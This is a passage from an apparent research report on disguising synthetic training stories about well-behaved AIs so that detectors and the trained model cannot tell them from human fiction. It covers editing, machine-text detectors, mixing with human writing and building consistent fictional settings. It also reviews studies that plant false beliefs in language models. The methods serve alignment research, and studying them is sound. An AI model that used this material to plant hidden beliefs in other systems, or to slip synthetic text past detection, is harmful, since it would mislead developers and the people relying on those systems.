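Editors remove what reads badly, which is not always what identifies a text as machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for grammatical patterns that were common in the machine-written paragraphs but not in the published ones. The editors changed phrases of one type, such as "a mix of pride and" or "a sense of wonder and", 54% of the time. They changed phrases of another type, such as "the weight of past grievances", only 27% of the time.

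Mentioning the weight of past grievances is fine in one story, but similar phrases in hundreds of stories are a sign of machine writing. An editor working on one paragraph at a time can't notice this repetition. The same is true of single words. Any one use of "unspoken" might be apt, but the word appeared in about 15% of the machine-written paragraphs.

Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of human stories and 10% of synthetic ones, and editors remove half of the synthetic uses. The gap falls from nine percentage points to four, and an observer needs about five times as many stories to identify the source. But the total variation distance for 12,000 stories is still above 0.999 by the formula for whole collections, since 2 exp(−12,000 × 0.04² / 2) is about 0.0001. Editing that halves every telltale habit could therefore make a single story noticeably harder to classify while still leaving a corpus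 of this size almost perfectly separable.

A list of such phrases would help, and so would using many editors. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, they averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 changes per paragraph, and they often disagreed about which passages needed work. The researchers welcome this disagreement because it keeps the edited texts from all sounding alike. If one person edited every story, that person's preferences could become a new pattern.

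### Detecting machine text that people have edited

The 2024 study measured whether editing made the paragraphs better. Twelve of the writers ranked versions of 200 paragraphs from best to worst without knowing which was which. The versions edited by people had an average rank of 1.5, those edited by a language model 2.0, and the unedited ones 2.5. We cannot infer from the rankings whether a detector or a trained model would take the best version for human writing.

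The later test used Pangram to choose the better of two texts. On pairs from the edited paragraphs, its choices matched the writers' preferences only 56.5% of the time. The writers usually preferred the human-edited version, so the match should have been much closer if editing had reliably lowered Pangram's scores. This suggests that line editing did not consistently change the scores, but it is far from a direct test, because some of the pairs probably compared two versions without any human edits and the researchers broke ties at random.

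A detector that gives a graded score does register human editing. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, estimate the extent of machine editing word by word. For each word, their detector predicts whether a machine edited it and, if so, how large the change was on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging these predictions over a text gives the scope Q, which is the share of words affected, and the intensity M, which is the average size of the changes among them. The overall amount of machine editing is

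S = QM.

If a machine lightly rewords half of a text, with an intensity of 0.2, S is 0.1. If it replaces a tenth of the text completely, S is also 0.1, but all the evidence is in one place.

To train the detector, Bao and colleagues aligned machine-edited texts with their human originals. A word kept from the original counts as unedited. A word with no counterpart in the original gets an intensity of 1, and a substituted word gets 1 minus its similarity in context to the word it replaced. Once trained, the detector needs only the finished text. It separated edited from unedited words with an AUROC of 0.885, and classified whole texts as human-written, machine-edited or machine-written with a macro-F1 of 0.916.

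S fell when people edited machine-written texts but hardly changed when they edited human-written ones. The second result serves as a control, showing that S does not fall with just any revision. Human editing seems to remove something specific to machine writing.

To make stories indistinguishable to this detector, editing would have to lower their scores until the distribution matched that of human stories. Because S is an average, it may fall a long way when an editor rewrites the opening and the ending, even if the untouched middle remains as recognisable as before. The best classifier in *StoryScope* used at most 512 tokens of each story, so a few untouched paragraphs may be enough to reveal the source.

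A trained model might represent machine involvement as a matter of degree too. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained probes on a language model's activations to distinguish human from machine writing, then applied them to human texts that a machine had edited more or less heavily. Heavier editing moved a text closer to the machine-written side, with a strong correlation for one kind of probe and a moderate one for the other.

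So a model's activations can contain graded information about how much of a text came from a machine, but the probes do not show whether or how this affects what the model learns. If a model learns gradually less from a story the more synthetic it looks, partial editing would bring a partial benefit. If learning falls only beyond some threshold, editing might achieve nothing until it brings the story back below it. And if models do not learn any less from stories that look synthetic, as most of the experiments with planted facts suggest, neither kind of editing would help by hiding their origin.

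### Training a model to edit like a person

Editing every story by hand is a lot of work. The stories in Anthropic's later set average about 2,500 tokens, or 1,900 words, so at the rate of about eight changes per 205 words, each would need more than 70 changes on average. It takes less work to have people edit a sample and then train a model to imitate their edits.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* describes how to do this. By then the researchers had 1,282 pairs of machine-written and human-edited paragraphs. They used 1,000 for training, roughly 200,000 words, which is about as much text as 110 of Anthropic's stories. They finetuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to follow the same steps as the writers. The model lists the passages in a draft that need work, proposes a replacement for each, and inserts the replacements.

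They also trained a reward model to predict how highly a writer would rate a paragraph. For each of 100 new drafts, the editing model produced 20 edited versions, and the reward model scored them all. The researchers discarded any version that scored below the draft, then kept the best one and another chosen at random. Nine professional writers ranked the results, again without knowing which was which.

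| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited version with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Random edited version | 2.09 |
| Unedited draft | 2.26 |

A random edit was only slightly better than no edit, even though the reward model had already removed the worst candidates. Most of the improvement came from choosing among many attempts, so a developer who accepted whatever the editing model produced would get much less benefit from this method.

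The method may also move text towards human writing. One version of the reward model, trained only on machine-written paragraphs and their edited versions, picked the human text in 99.8% of pairs on the set where GPT-4o had done badly. The flaws that editors fix in machine prose therefore seem to overlap with the features that distinguish it from human prose, at least for texts like these. But the researchers did not run a detector on the edited drafts, and because a language model did the editing, a detector like EditLens might find that model's traces.

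In the 2024 study, where models edited from examples in the prompt without any finetuning, they were good at simplifying overwritten sentences but mostly unable to supply missing detail. They usually replaced a cliché with fewer and plainer words, where a writer would often find something new to say. If a finetuned editor has the same weaknesses, it could turn 12,000 ornate stories into uniformly plain ones that might be just as easy to group.

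Having people mark the faults and a model repair them does not help much. In the 2024 study, the models' edits ranked no higher when a writer had marked the passages than when the models found the passages themselves. The difficulty was in writing a good replacement, so a developer who pays people to edit should have them rewrite passages rather than mark them.

It may be better still to involve people before the model starts writing. In a further test, the researchers asked several models to write paragraphs from either 30-word summaries or detailed ones of 150 to 200 words, and a retrained reward model scored the results out of 10. With the short summaries, the models' median scores were between 4.8 and 6.6. With the detailed ones, the newest models reached about 7, while creative writing students working from the same details had a median of 8.6. These scores come from a model, not from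 readers, and the detailed summaries were at least half as long as the finished paragraphs.

For training stories, a person could write the outline, including the plot turns and the unusual details that models tend to leave out, and a model could then write the prose. This would put human work into the parts of a story that paraphrase and line editing cannot change. The person would also decide what the AI character does, so the developer would not have to worry about a later edit changing it by accident.

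## Mixing synthetic stories with human-written fiction

Instead of paraphrasing or editing synthetic stories, a developer can mix them with human-written fiction. This can mean shuffling whole stories through the corpus, packing human and synthetic stories into the same training window, or joining human and machine passages within one story. Each method leaves the trained model with different clues about which text is synthetic.

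### Shuffling, packing and joining

Shuffling removes clues that come from the order of the training data, because no long stretch of training consists only of synthetic stories. It also dilutes the stories' telltale features across the corpus, but a model that can recognise a synthetic story on its own can still recognise it between two human-written ones.

Models train on windows of a fixed number of tokens, and developers usually fill each window with several documents placed end to end, which is called packing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), for instance, filled windows of 2,048 tokens with synthetic documents that all treated the same animal as people's favourite. Unless the training code prevents it, the model can use the earlier documents in a window to predict the later ones. If they are all synthetic stories and the first features a Dr Chen, the model can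 predict better by expecting another Chen in the second. If the window also contains human stories, the earlier text is a poorer guide to the generator's habits.

The number of stories that fit in a window depends on the window's length. A typical story from Anthropic's later set has about 2,500 tokens, which is too long for a 2,048-token window, but six would fit in the 16,384-token windows that Tice and colleagues used for midtraining. The developer also has to avoid creating a new pattern in how the stories are mixed. If every window holds exactly three human and three synthetic stories, a model that has identified three synthetic ones among the first five can infer that the sixth is human. Choosing each story's source independently at random prevents this.

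Joining combines human and generated text within a story. A person can write the opening and a generator model the rest, or the generator can write an AI character into an existing plot, as Tice and colleagues did with *Huckleberry Finn*. If a person wrote half the words in a story, phrases the generator overuses would appear about half as often as in a fully generated one. If a person wrote the opening, a detector that processes only that part would be given no generated text.

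The trained model, however, learns to predict the whole story, including the point where the writer changes. In a novel with an added AI character, the machine prose begins where the AI speaks or acts. The setting and the other characters stay the same, so the difference in style may be easier to learn than it would be from two unrelated stories. This problem is worse with a famous novel like *Huckleberry Finn*. The web contains many copies of it, and a large model may have memorized parts almost word for word, so every added line would stand out.

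An obscure novel would avoid that problem. The developer could also have people write some of the AI character's scenes and the generator write some of the scenes without the character, so that machine prose no longer tracks the character's appearances. Nobody seems to have tested either idea. The rewritten novels' weak results in the experiments by Tice and colleagues may have been unrelated to the joins between human and machine prose.

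### When the subject gives a story away

Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus contains 12,000 synthetic stories about well-behaved AIs (about the size of Anthropic's later set) and 500 human ones. Someone who knows these totals and picks a story at random knows before reading it that it has a 96% chance (12,000/12,500) of being synthetic. Better prose does not lower this figure. If a person and a machine would be equally likely to write the story's words, reading them provides no further evidence, and the probability stays at 96%.

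A story may be more likely synthetic than human-written even if its prose seems distinctly human. In this example, the odds are 24 to 1 that a story is synthetic. If its style is ten times as likely to come from a person as from the generator, the odds fall to 2.4 to 1, which is still about a 71% chance that it is synthetic. In the next table, the number of synthetic stories stays at 12,000 and the number of human-written ones varies.

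| Human stories about well-behaved AIs | Probability that such a story is synthetic |
|---|---|
| 500 | 96% |
| 1,333 | 90% |
| 4,000 | 75% |
| 12,000 | 50% |

A story about an AI character is equally likely to be synthetic or human-written only if the mix contains as many human-written stories on that subject as synthetic ones. Adding a million human-written stories about the sea would leave the figure in the first row at 96%.

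The trained model does not receive these totals. If it could not distinguish the synthetic prose from human prose, identifying the synthetic stories would not help it predict their words, so this training would not teach it to do so. It might still treat the stories as suspect if it had learned from other documents that developers plant them. A story's subject matters more when the synthetic prose is distinguishable, because the model can then use the subject to predict the names and phrases the generator tends to repeat. Human stories about kind AIs weaken the connection between the subject and those words, but 500 of them would not weaken it much.

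How well a document's subject identifies it as synthetic depends on how narrowly one defines the subject. Tice and colleagues made a corpus with little writing about AI by using a keyword list to remove about 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens of web text. They also added 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about aligned AIs to the unfiltered text. If the filter gives a fair estimate of how much of the web text was about AI, only about 10% of the AI-related text in the combined corpus was synthetic, so the subject of AI alone would be weak evidence that a document is synthetic.

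The particular scenarios would reveal much more. The team generated an average of 2,815 aligned documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, and each document also explained why the AI had rejected the misaligned option. People are unlikely to have written thousands of texts about the same invented dilemma, so most documents about it would be synthetic. A developer can make each scenario less conspicuous without any human fiction by using more scenarios and writing fewer stories about each, but the stories would still be about well-behaved AIs.

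### The supply of human stories

No one seems to have published a count of human-written stories with well-behaved AI characters. The 46.5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues removed included journalism and research as well as fiction, and their filter did not separate good AIs from bad ones. Removing this text reduced misaligned choices, which suggests that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse on the whole, but the result does not show how much of that writing portrays AIs behaving well.

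Exceptions include many of Isaac Asimov's robots, the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and Data in *Star Trek*. These works are still in copyright, and the best-known ones may already be in a pretraining corpus, so adding them might only duplicate existing text. In the United States, copyright has expired on books published before 1931, but few of those are candidates. L. Frank Baum's Oz books have a loyal clockwork man called Tik-Tok, but in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots nearly exterminate humanity.

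A developer who wanted newer fiction would need permission from its rights holders, and no existing licence seems to cover a large collection of stories about kind AIs. Some of the stories would also contain conduct the developer did not want to teach. Commissioning new stories would give the developer more control, but increasing the example's 500 human stories to 12,000 would require another 11,500, or about 22 million words at the average length of Anthropic's later stories.

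The other way to reach equal numbers is to use fewer synthetic stories. Five hundred stories of 2,500 tokens come to 1.25 million tokens, which may be enough. In *Believe It or Not*, models usually came to believe planted facts after training on 1 million to 5 million tokens, so 500 stories would be near the bottom of the range. For the more plausible claims, repeating far fewer distinct documents did not weaken the model's belief. For one of the least plausible, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%, although the total amount of training was the same.

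A developer might therefore be able to train several times on 500 human and 500 synthetic stories. But these results concern facts, and teaching a disposition to behave well may require more varied examples. Repetition would also give the model more chances to memorise each story, including whatever marks it as synthetic.

### What web text changes

Most mixing experiments have added ordinary web text rather than fiction, and they were not designed to hide which text was synthetic. They are still useful because they show what happens when a model trains only on synthetic documents.

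In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers added an equal number of web pages to their synthetic documents because models trained on the documents alone kept bringing up the planted fact. One set of documents claimed that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done well in trials and won unanimous approval. A user might ask for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, and the model would work Relyvrio into the plot. Adding the web pages made models bring up the planted facts less often, and they believed the facts about as strongly as before.

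The researchers also told some models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked what it was. Models trained without web text sometimes named the planted fact. They did so about equally often when told that the information was true, so they named it because the topic was prominent, not because they had detected a falsehood. Models trained with web text mixed in named it less often.

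Starting every synthetic document with the same short tag, and not training the model to predict the tag, worked better still. The model then learned to raise the planted fact mainly when the tag was present. The tag marked every synthetic document and none of the web pages, yet the model still came to believe the facts, so a perfectly reliable sign that text was synthetic was not enough to make the model seriously discount it. However, nothing in the training linked the tag to unreliable text, and that link was what made a tag matter in the alias experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

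Mixing in web text does not remove the quirks of the synthetic documents. When the researchers asked models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often mentioned the planted fact, probably because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages did.

Others add web text to make a planted fact less prominent, but researchers at Apollo Research sometimes left it out because they wanted the fact to be more prominent. Their models could often recall the fact when asked directly but did not use it in a task. They recommend adding web text when a fact should remain subtle and suggest leaving it out when the model has to act on the fact. A developer of training stories faces a similar choice, because the stories are supposed to encourage good conduct in situations very different from those they describe. Enough unrelated text to stop a model from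 mentioning AI characters where they don't belong, such as in a cake recipe, might also weaken the characters' influence on its conduct when that influence is needed.

### Traces of a narrow subject

A model's activations can also reveal what it trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text before and after finetuning. They averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens and decoded it into words. For a model finetuned on false claims about baking, for example, the decoded words included "culinary". When they added the same change to the model's activations as it wrote, it produced text resembling the finetuning documents.

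The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 finetuned models had learned. The agent identified at least the general topic or aim for 91% of the models when it could also send each one up to five prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every finetuning document is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the relevant part of the finetuned model's activations with the original model's. This made predictions of the finetuning documents worse in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary web text in two.

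Adding web pages to the synthetic documents weakened the trace. The team tested this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, keeping the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and adding up to 80,000 web pages. As few as 4,000 pages made a clear difference. With 40,000 pages, the agents' average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 pages brought the trace down to the level of an untrained topic but also reduced the model's belief in the planted facts. Belief declined less in the other two models.

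The observer in this study was an agent that could compare a model with its earlier version. A trained model normally can't make that comparison, so the result does not show that it can identify its own training stories. The trace also reflects what the documents were about rather than who wrote them. Twelve thousand human-written stories about kind AIs might leave much the same trace, though the researchers did not test human-written documents on a single topic.

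Still, the explanation suggests why a corpus of training stories should include some fiction without AI characters. If an AI faces a moral test in every story, the model can become more accurate by always predicting one. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar problem, in which chats taught Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification all the time. Stories in which an AI books a train ticket and nothing else happens could help, and a generator could write them as well as a person.

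When the stories are mixed in may matter too. Google DeepMind's team got better results by training on synthetic and ordinary chats together. Training on synthetic chats alone, after the ordinary ones, was much more likely to produce strange behaviour. The synthetic chats contained no examples of tool use, and without ordinary chats alongside them, the model sometimes became worse at using tools. By analogy, a developer might do better to shuffle stories into the rest of the midtraining data than to train on them separately at the end. Shuffling would also remove the clue that comes from their order.

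### Choosing what to mix in

Niklaus and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of texts to mix with synthetic data. In one set of runs, tutorials rewritten from high-quality web pages made up half of the training data for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They varied the other half and averaged the model's scores, out of 100, on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language.

| Other half of the training data | Average score |
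|---|---|
| DCLM, a filtered collection of web text | 14.32 |
| High-quality pages from FineWeb, another web collection | 14.30 |
| Low-quality pages from FineWeb | 13.61 |
| Cosmopedia, a machine-written collection | 12.99 |
| More of the same tutorials | 12.32 |

Mixing also improved the results for three other formats, although the gain for maths problems was only 0.11 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Most of the overall gain came from tests of common sense and everyday language. Niklaus and colleagues think that web text restores a variety of language that the synthetic text lacks. In a further test, every synthetic share from 10% to 90% beat web text alone, and shares between 60% and 80% did best. The best mixture for general ability could therefore contain more synthetic text than human text, in which case an observer who guessed that a text was synthetic would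 be right more often than not.

The low-quality pages complemented the tutorials better than Cosmopedia did, even though a model trained only on those pages scored 8.83, compared with 10.33 for one trained only on Cosmopedia. This suggests that even poor human writing can add something that more machine writing does not. The evidence is thin, because the gap of 0.62 points between the two mixtures is only slightly larger than the variation between some runs. Cosmopedia was also the better complement when the tutorials came from low-quality pages, perhaps because both halves of the other mixture then had the same source.

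If the result carries over to fiction, a developer who cannot obtain enough published stories might do better to add rough amateur fiction than more synthetic stories on other subjects. Amateurs may also have written more stories about friendly robots than publishers have released. The developer would still need the writers' permission, and would have to check that recent stories posted as human work were not written by a language model.

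## Setting stories in a realistic world

Even when synthetic stories are mixed with human-written fiction, a capable model can compare their settings with what it knows about cities, institutions, dates and how organisations use AI. If a story gives an AI bookkeeper powers that no company would grant, the model has some reason to think that the writer did not know the subject. One such mistake is weak evidence that a machine wrote the story, since novelists also make mistakes and invent hospitals and streets. Similar mistakes across thousands of stories would be stronger evidence.

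Claims about AI systems may be the easiest for a model to check. Some of the system prompts (instructions at the start of a chat) that Claude wrote for Anthropic's training data described the model as having tools or information it lacked. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the model usually rejected the premise. They recommend prompts that explain how the model would get the information it needs, and warn that a model would not believe it was president of the United States. A model reading a story cannot check the character's tools as it can check its own in a chat, but it may still have learned what AI agents can and cannot do at work.

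Models can also recognise many invented names. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* measured how likely a small model was to call entities real or fictional. Before any finetuning, the model could distinguish real entities both from famous fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from names it had never encountered, such as the Ondari River. So a model will not necessarily mistake an invented town for a real but obscure one.

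### Detail and contradiction

Concrete detail makes a story look more like human work. The human-written stories in *StoryScope* mentioned specific works or authors about twice as often as the machine-written ones, and professional editors often replaced a model's vague phrases with particular facts. But if a generator makes up a detail about the real world, the rest of the corpus can contradict it.

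Even a low error rate per detail puts errors in many stories. If each story contains ten checkable details and the generator gets each one right 95% of the time, only about 60% of the stories will be free of errors (0.95¹⁰). In a set of 12,000 stories, about 4,800 will contain at least one. The developer can avoid these errors by leaving the details out, but the stories will then be vague, a common fault of machine-written prose.

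Anthropic mostly leaves real-world details out of its synthetic documents. The instructions that Kutasov and colleagues published in May 2026 ask for documents that look extremely realistic and are as long as real ones, but contain no facts about the world beyond those in Claude's constitution. The generator may not include dates, author names, links or people with credentials. Kutasov and colleagues exclude experts because such people either don't exist or never said what the document attributes to them. The generator may mention invented people who would have left no trace on the internet, but may not name them. A document can also start without a title or introduction, as if it were an excerpt from something longer.

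According to the instructions, dates and author names add no realism and "risk introducing contradictions". A story may name its characters, but the names should be unusual and memorable, and the generator must avoid common ones such as Smith and Johnson. The reviewer who rewrites the drafts also checks for invented details, because false claims in training data could teach the model to make things up. A document may be written as a blog post from Anthropic or from another, unnamed organisation.

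Anthropic wrote these rules mainly to keep documents about its constitution accurate. Many of those documents imitate web pages, and it isn't unusual for a web page to have no date. But fiction usually needs people and places, and a large set of stories that follows the rules strictly could show a pattern that human-written stories don't. If 40% of human-written stories mentioned a year, for example, the chance that 20 chosen at random would all lack one is about 1 in 27,000, so 20 synthetic stories without a year would stand out. A set of stories with no characters named Smith or Johnson could also stand out.

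Anthropic's first set of stories largely avoided the dilemma, because openly fictional stories about superintelligent AI need few claims about present-day institutions. The stories still improved the model's conduct, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether more realistic settings would have worked better.

### Three kinds of setting

A developer can set stories in real places and include only checked facts, invent a place and keep it consistent across stories, or make the setting openly speculative.

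| Setting | What a model could check | What the pipeline needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real place, checked facts | Each detail against the rest of the corpus | Fact sheets and a check of every claim | Errors, and facts that go out of date |
| Invented place | Whether the stories agree with one another | A shared world description, screened names and checks across stories | Nothing outside the set mentions the place |
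| Openly speculative | Whether each story agrees with itself | A consistency check within each story | Distance from the trained model's real work |

For a real setting, the developer prepares a fact sheet for each place and workplace, covering local geography, the relevant rules and what AI systems could do there in the year of the story. The generator may use only these facts. A second model then lists every claim about the world in the finished story and checks each one against the sheet. Everything the generator invents should be too minor to leave a public record. An argument in a small firm's office is suitable, but a fire that closes a major hospital is not, because it would have been in the news.

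A developer might try to avoid contradictions by dating the story after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. *Believe It or Not* includes planted claims of this kind, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, and nothing in the model's earlier training data contradicted them. But if the developer reuses the stories to train a later model, that model's earlier training data may cover what really happened and contradict the stories.

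An invented setting needs a description that every story has to follow. *Believe It or Not* calls such a description a universe context, and its universe contexts cover the consequences of a false claim as well as the claim itself. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, a reader would want to know whether the Earth's year would change length. Similarly, if AI agents in a story world can sign contracts, the description should establish who pays when one makes a mistake.

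*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) expands one description into 33,000 document ideas. The researchers drew 11 key facts from the description and had a model propose 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. The generator then wrote one to ten documents for each idea. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a similar pipeline in which some documents state the fact outright, while others take it for granted or mention it in passing. A final edit removes hedging and any reference to the true version. The same approach would suit an invented workplace, since people rarely explain the place where they work.

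Checking every story against every other is impractical, since 12,000 stories form about 72 million pairs. Extracting each story's claims about the shared world and comparing them with the description of that world takes much less work. When a story adds something lasting, such as a character's promotion, the developer adds it to the description before generating more stories. Consistency is probably worth the effort even if it doesn't make the stories harder to identify as synthetic, because removing contradictions helped much more with planting facts than making the documents realistic did.

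The names need checking too. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that builds new names from the letter patterns of real ones. The researchers removed any that matched existing entities or dictionary words, but could not guarantee that the rest were absent from a model's training data because they could not inspect all of it.

Too many unfamiliar names may make a model less likely to accept true statements. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) put 100 invented statements in a prompt, followed by a true one, and asked the model whether the last statement was correct. Some prompts used well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean. Others used meaningless new names, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates.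 Across 21 models, the new names generally had the larger effect, and models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. A list of bare assertions in a prompt is very different from a training story, so this is only a hint, but it suggests putting an invented town in a familiar country instead of inventing the country too.

An invented place is also never mentioned outside the stories. The developer could generate other documents from the same world, such as a staff newsletter that refers to the events of a story, or reviews and forum threads about the story itself. The newsletter would only add more fiction, but a review by an invented reader would make a false claim about the real world. These documents would also refer only to one another, so a model could still group them and detect that nothing else in the corpus links to them. Publishing the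 stories might attract some real reviews, though probably not many for a set of 12,000.

Stories set in a shared world are also easier to group, because they have places and characters in common. Human writers produce series too, but rarely thousands of stories about one small firm. A developer could limit this overlap by creating, say, 300 worlds with 40 stories in each.

Speculative settings are the easiest to write because each story only has to be internally consistent. Strange settings are also normal in human science fiction, so using one does not suggest that a machine wrote the story. But the AI characters in these settings do work very unlike the trained model's. Training on synthetic documents has usually worked best in situations close to the ones described, so stories set in a realistic office might teach more about conduct in offices, even if the setting does not make them harder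 to recognize as synthetic. Although many stories in Anthropic's later set were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, they also had new psychological content, so their benefit may have had nothing to do with the setting.

### Plausible claims are easier to plant

The best evidence that plausibility matters comes from *Believe It or Not*, which measured how plausible each of its 24 false claims was to the original model before any training. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with one answer that fitted the false claim and one that fitted the truth. They normalised the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, then averaged the logarithm of the false answer's share. For example, if a model assigns 20% to the false answer and 60% to the true one, the false answer's share is 25%, and its logarithm is about −1.4. A share of 1% has a logarithm of about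 −4.6.

On most measures, this score for the model's prior accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how firmly the model held each claim after training (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a much weaker guide. A developer who wants to know how plausible a model finds a setting should therefore measure probabilities rather than ask the model.

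Part of this relationship may reflect how likely the claims seemed to the model before training. Claims about events after its knowledge cutoff often seemed likely already, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and trained it on versions in which they never happened. The model therefore had less to learn in those cases. The exact figure is also uncertain because there were only 24 claims.

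It is unclear how much of this carries over to stories. The researchers tested isolated facts and note that planting values or larger belief systems may be different. A story contains fewer explicit claims than a textbook passage, but it can still imply general ones, such as that companies let AI agents pay their suppliers and that an agent that finds its own mistake will report it. If plausibility affects what a model learns from fiction, it probably does so through claims like these.

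It makes sense to combine a setting the model finds likely with good conduct by the AI character that the model doesn't quite expect. A developer has no reason to make the setting surprising, but the model has little to learn from a story if it already fully expects the good conduct. The conduct need not seem far-fetched to the model. In the tests by Tice and colleagues, even the model trained on ordinary web text chose the aligned option in 55% of the questions based on articles.

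More capable models might be harder to convince. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* predicts that they will have stronger prior beliefs and notice conflicts more readily, but in *Believe It or Not*, larger models accepted planted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. The first paper also found that models acted on false facts more often when the facts were in a narrative style. This is only slight encouragement for stories, because the result concerned facts in a prompt.

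### One brief in three settings

For example, a brief could set a story in an ordinary workplace, where an AI agent pays suppliers for a builders' merchant. On Thursday, the agent discovers that it has paid an invoice twice because the supplier resent it under a new number. Nobody else has noticed. The agent tells the accounts manager, explains how it missed the duplicate and drafts a request for the money. She is annoyed at having to make an awkward phone call, and the story ends as she picks up the phone. Leaving her annoyed helps avoid the "conversion arc" and "propaganda" patterns that Google DeepMind's team found.

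In the real setting, the merchant is an unnamed firm in Leeds. The fact sheet includes the standard rate of VAT and the timetable of Bacs, a system British firms use for routine payments, which arrive on the third working day. If the agent sent the second payment on Wednesday, the supplier will receive it on Friday, so the money is still on its way when the agent finds the mistake. Without the sheet, a generator might have the supplier spend the money on Wednesday evening, which would contradict public descriptions of Bacs. The sheet must also show that a firm of this size could plausibly have had such an agent in the year of the story.

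For the invented setting, the firm becomes Dunmarrow Supplies in the town of Pellerby. In the world description, the firm has 40 employees and the agent can pay up to £5,000 without approval. In another story, the yard foreman complains that the accounts office is still checking every invoice by hand after the double payment. The consistency check would catch a third story in which the agent pays £9,000 without approval. Pellerby is still in England, so the developer also needs a short fact sheet, but nobody has to check the street names.

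The speculative version takes place on a freight station orbiting Saturn. The agent has paid a hauler twice for the same load of ice and tells the quartermaster. The station can have any payment system the writer likes, as long as it works the same way throughout the story. Some real-world facts still apply. A radio message from Saturn takes over an hour to reach Earth, so the quartermaster couldn't have a normal phone conversation with head office on Earth.

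All three versions can keep the agent's reasoning almost word for word, so a developer can use them to measure the effect of setting. Before training, the developer could stop each version just after the agent finds the mistake and measure how likely the base model is to continue with the agent reporting it or keeping quiet. Bad conduct might be more likely in the station version, because much of the model's training text about AIs in space is science fiction in which they turn on the crew. Training on the speculative stories would then have the most to correct, but those stories might also be the hardest for the model to learn from. To find out, the developer could turn a few thousand briefs into stories in all three settings, train a separate copy of the model on each setting's stories, and test the copies on ordinary office work.

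## What the techniques cost in quality, control and money

Making a story look more human changes its content as well as its style. A subplot or a minor character can make a story harder to recognise as synthetic, but it leaves fewer words to show how the AI character behaves. Every rewrite also costs money and can accidentally change what the character does or why.

### Stories spend most of their words on other things

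The best-documented example is Hyperstition AI, a small project that generates fiction about benevolent beings. The stories it supplied for the experiments by Tice and colleagues did much worse than the main documents.

The project began with about 5,000 novels, each retelling a public-domain plot with a helpful AI companion. Its founder, Aaron Silverbook, explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* (2025) that he borrowed the plots because language models are bad at ending a story at the right point. They fail to track which plot threads are still open, and the story loses its structure. For about the first 2,000 novels, the plots came from chatbot summaries of well-known books, and the rest came from an existing collection of plot summaries.

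*Special Persona Training* (2026) describes a later set of 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each. Their heroes are angelic beings who always help people, and each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. The plan was to avoid the bad reputation of AIs in fiction by teaching a model about a new kind of being, then telling the model it was one.

Tice and colleagues used about 881 million tokens of the novels and 346 million tokens of the angel stories. One of the study's authors later estimated that the angel stories had perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of good conduct as the main documents. At that ratio, a developer would need 600 million tokens of such stories to match the description in 30 million tokens of the main documents. Adding more text may not make up the difference, though. The novels did worse than the main documents used at the same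 stage, even though those came to only about 500 million tokens.

The estimate is one author's impression, and density is only one possible explanation. Tice and colleagues mention two others. The main documents are close to the test, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to apply lessons from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes decisions. They suggest generating both kinds of text from the same source for a fairer comparison.

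The angel stories may have reduced misaligned choices. When the prompt told the model trained on them that it was one of the beings, it chose fewer misaligned options than a model trained on ordinary web text. But the web text used to train the first model had most writing about AI removed, which reduces misaligned choices by itself, so the comparison does not show how much the stories contributed.

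Silverbook suspects that the stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well. He has become more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character. Anthropic's results with fiction are more encouraging. The narration in its later set follows the characters' thinking, so a scene can explain an AI's conduct while advancing the plot.

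Some of the apparent padding in a synthetic document may be useful. In *Believe It or Not*, models took up planted facts better from synthetic documents than from the same number of tokens of denser explanatory text, which stated and supported each claim without the setting of a news article or a textbook.

A developer can track density by measuring the share of a story's words that describe the AI character's conduct or reasons. If 475 words of a 1,900-word story do this, the density is 25%. Adding a 475-word subplot without the AI character lowers it to 20% and makes the story a quarter longer.

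### Weak generators and too much polish

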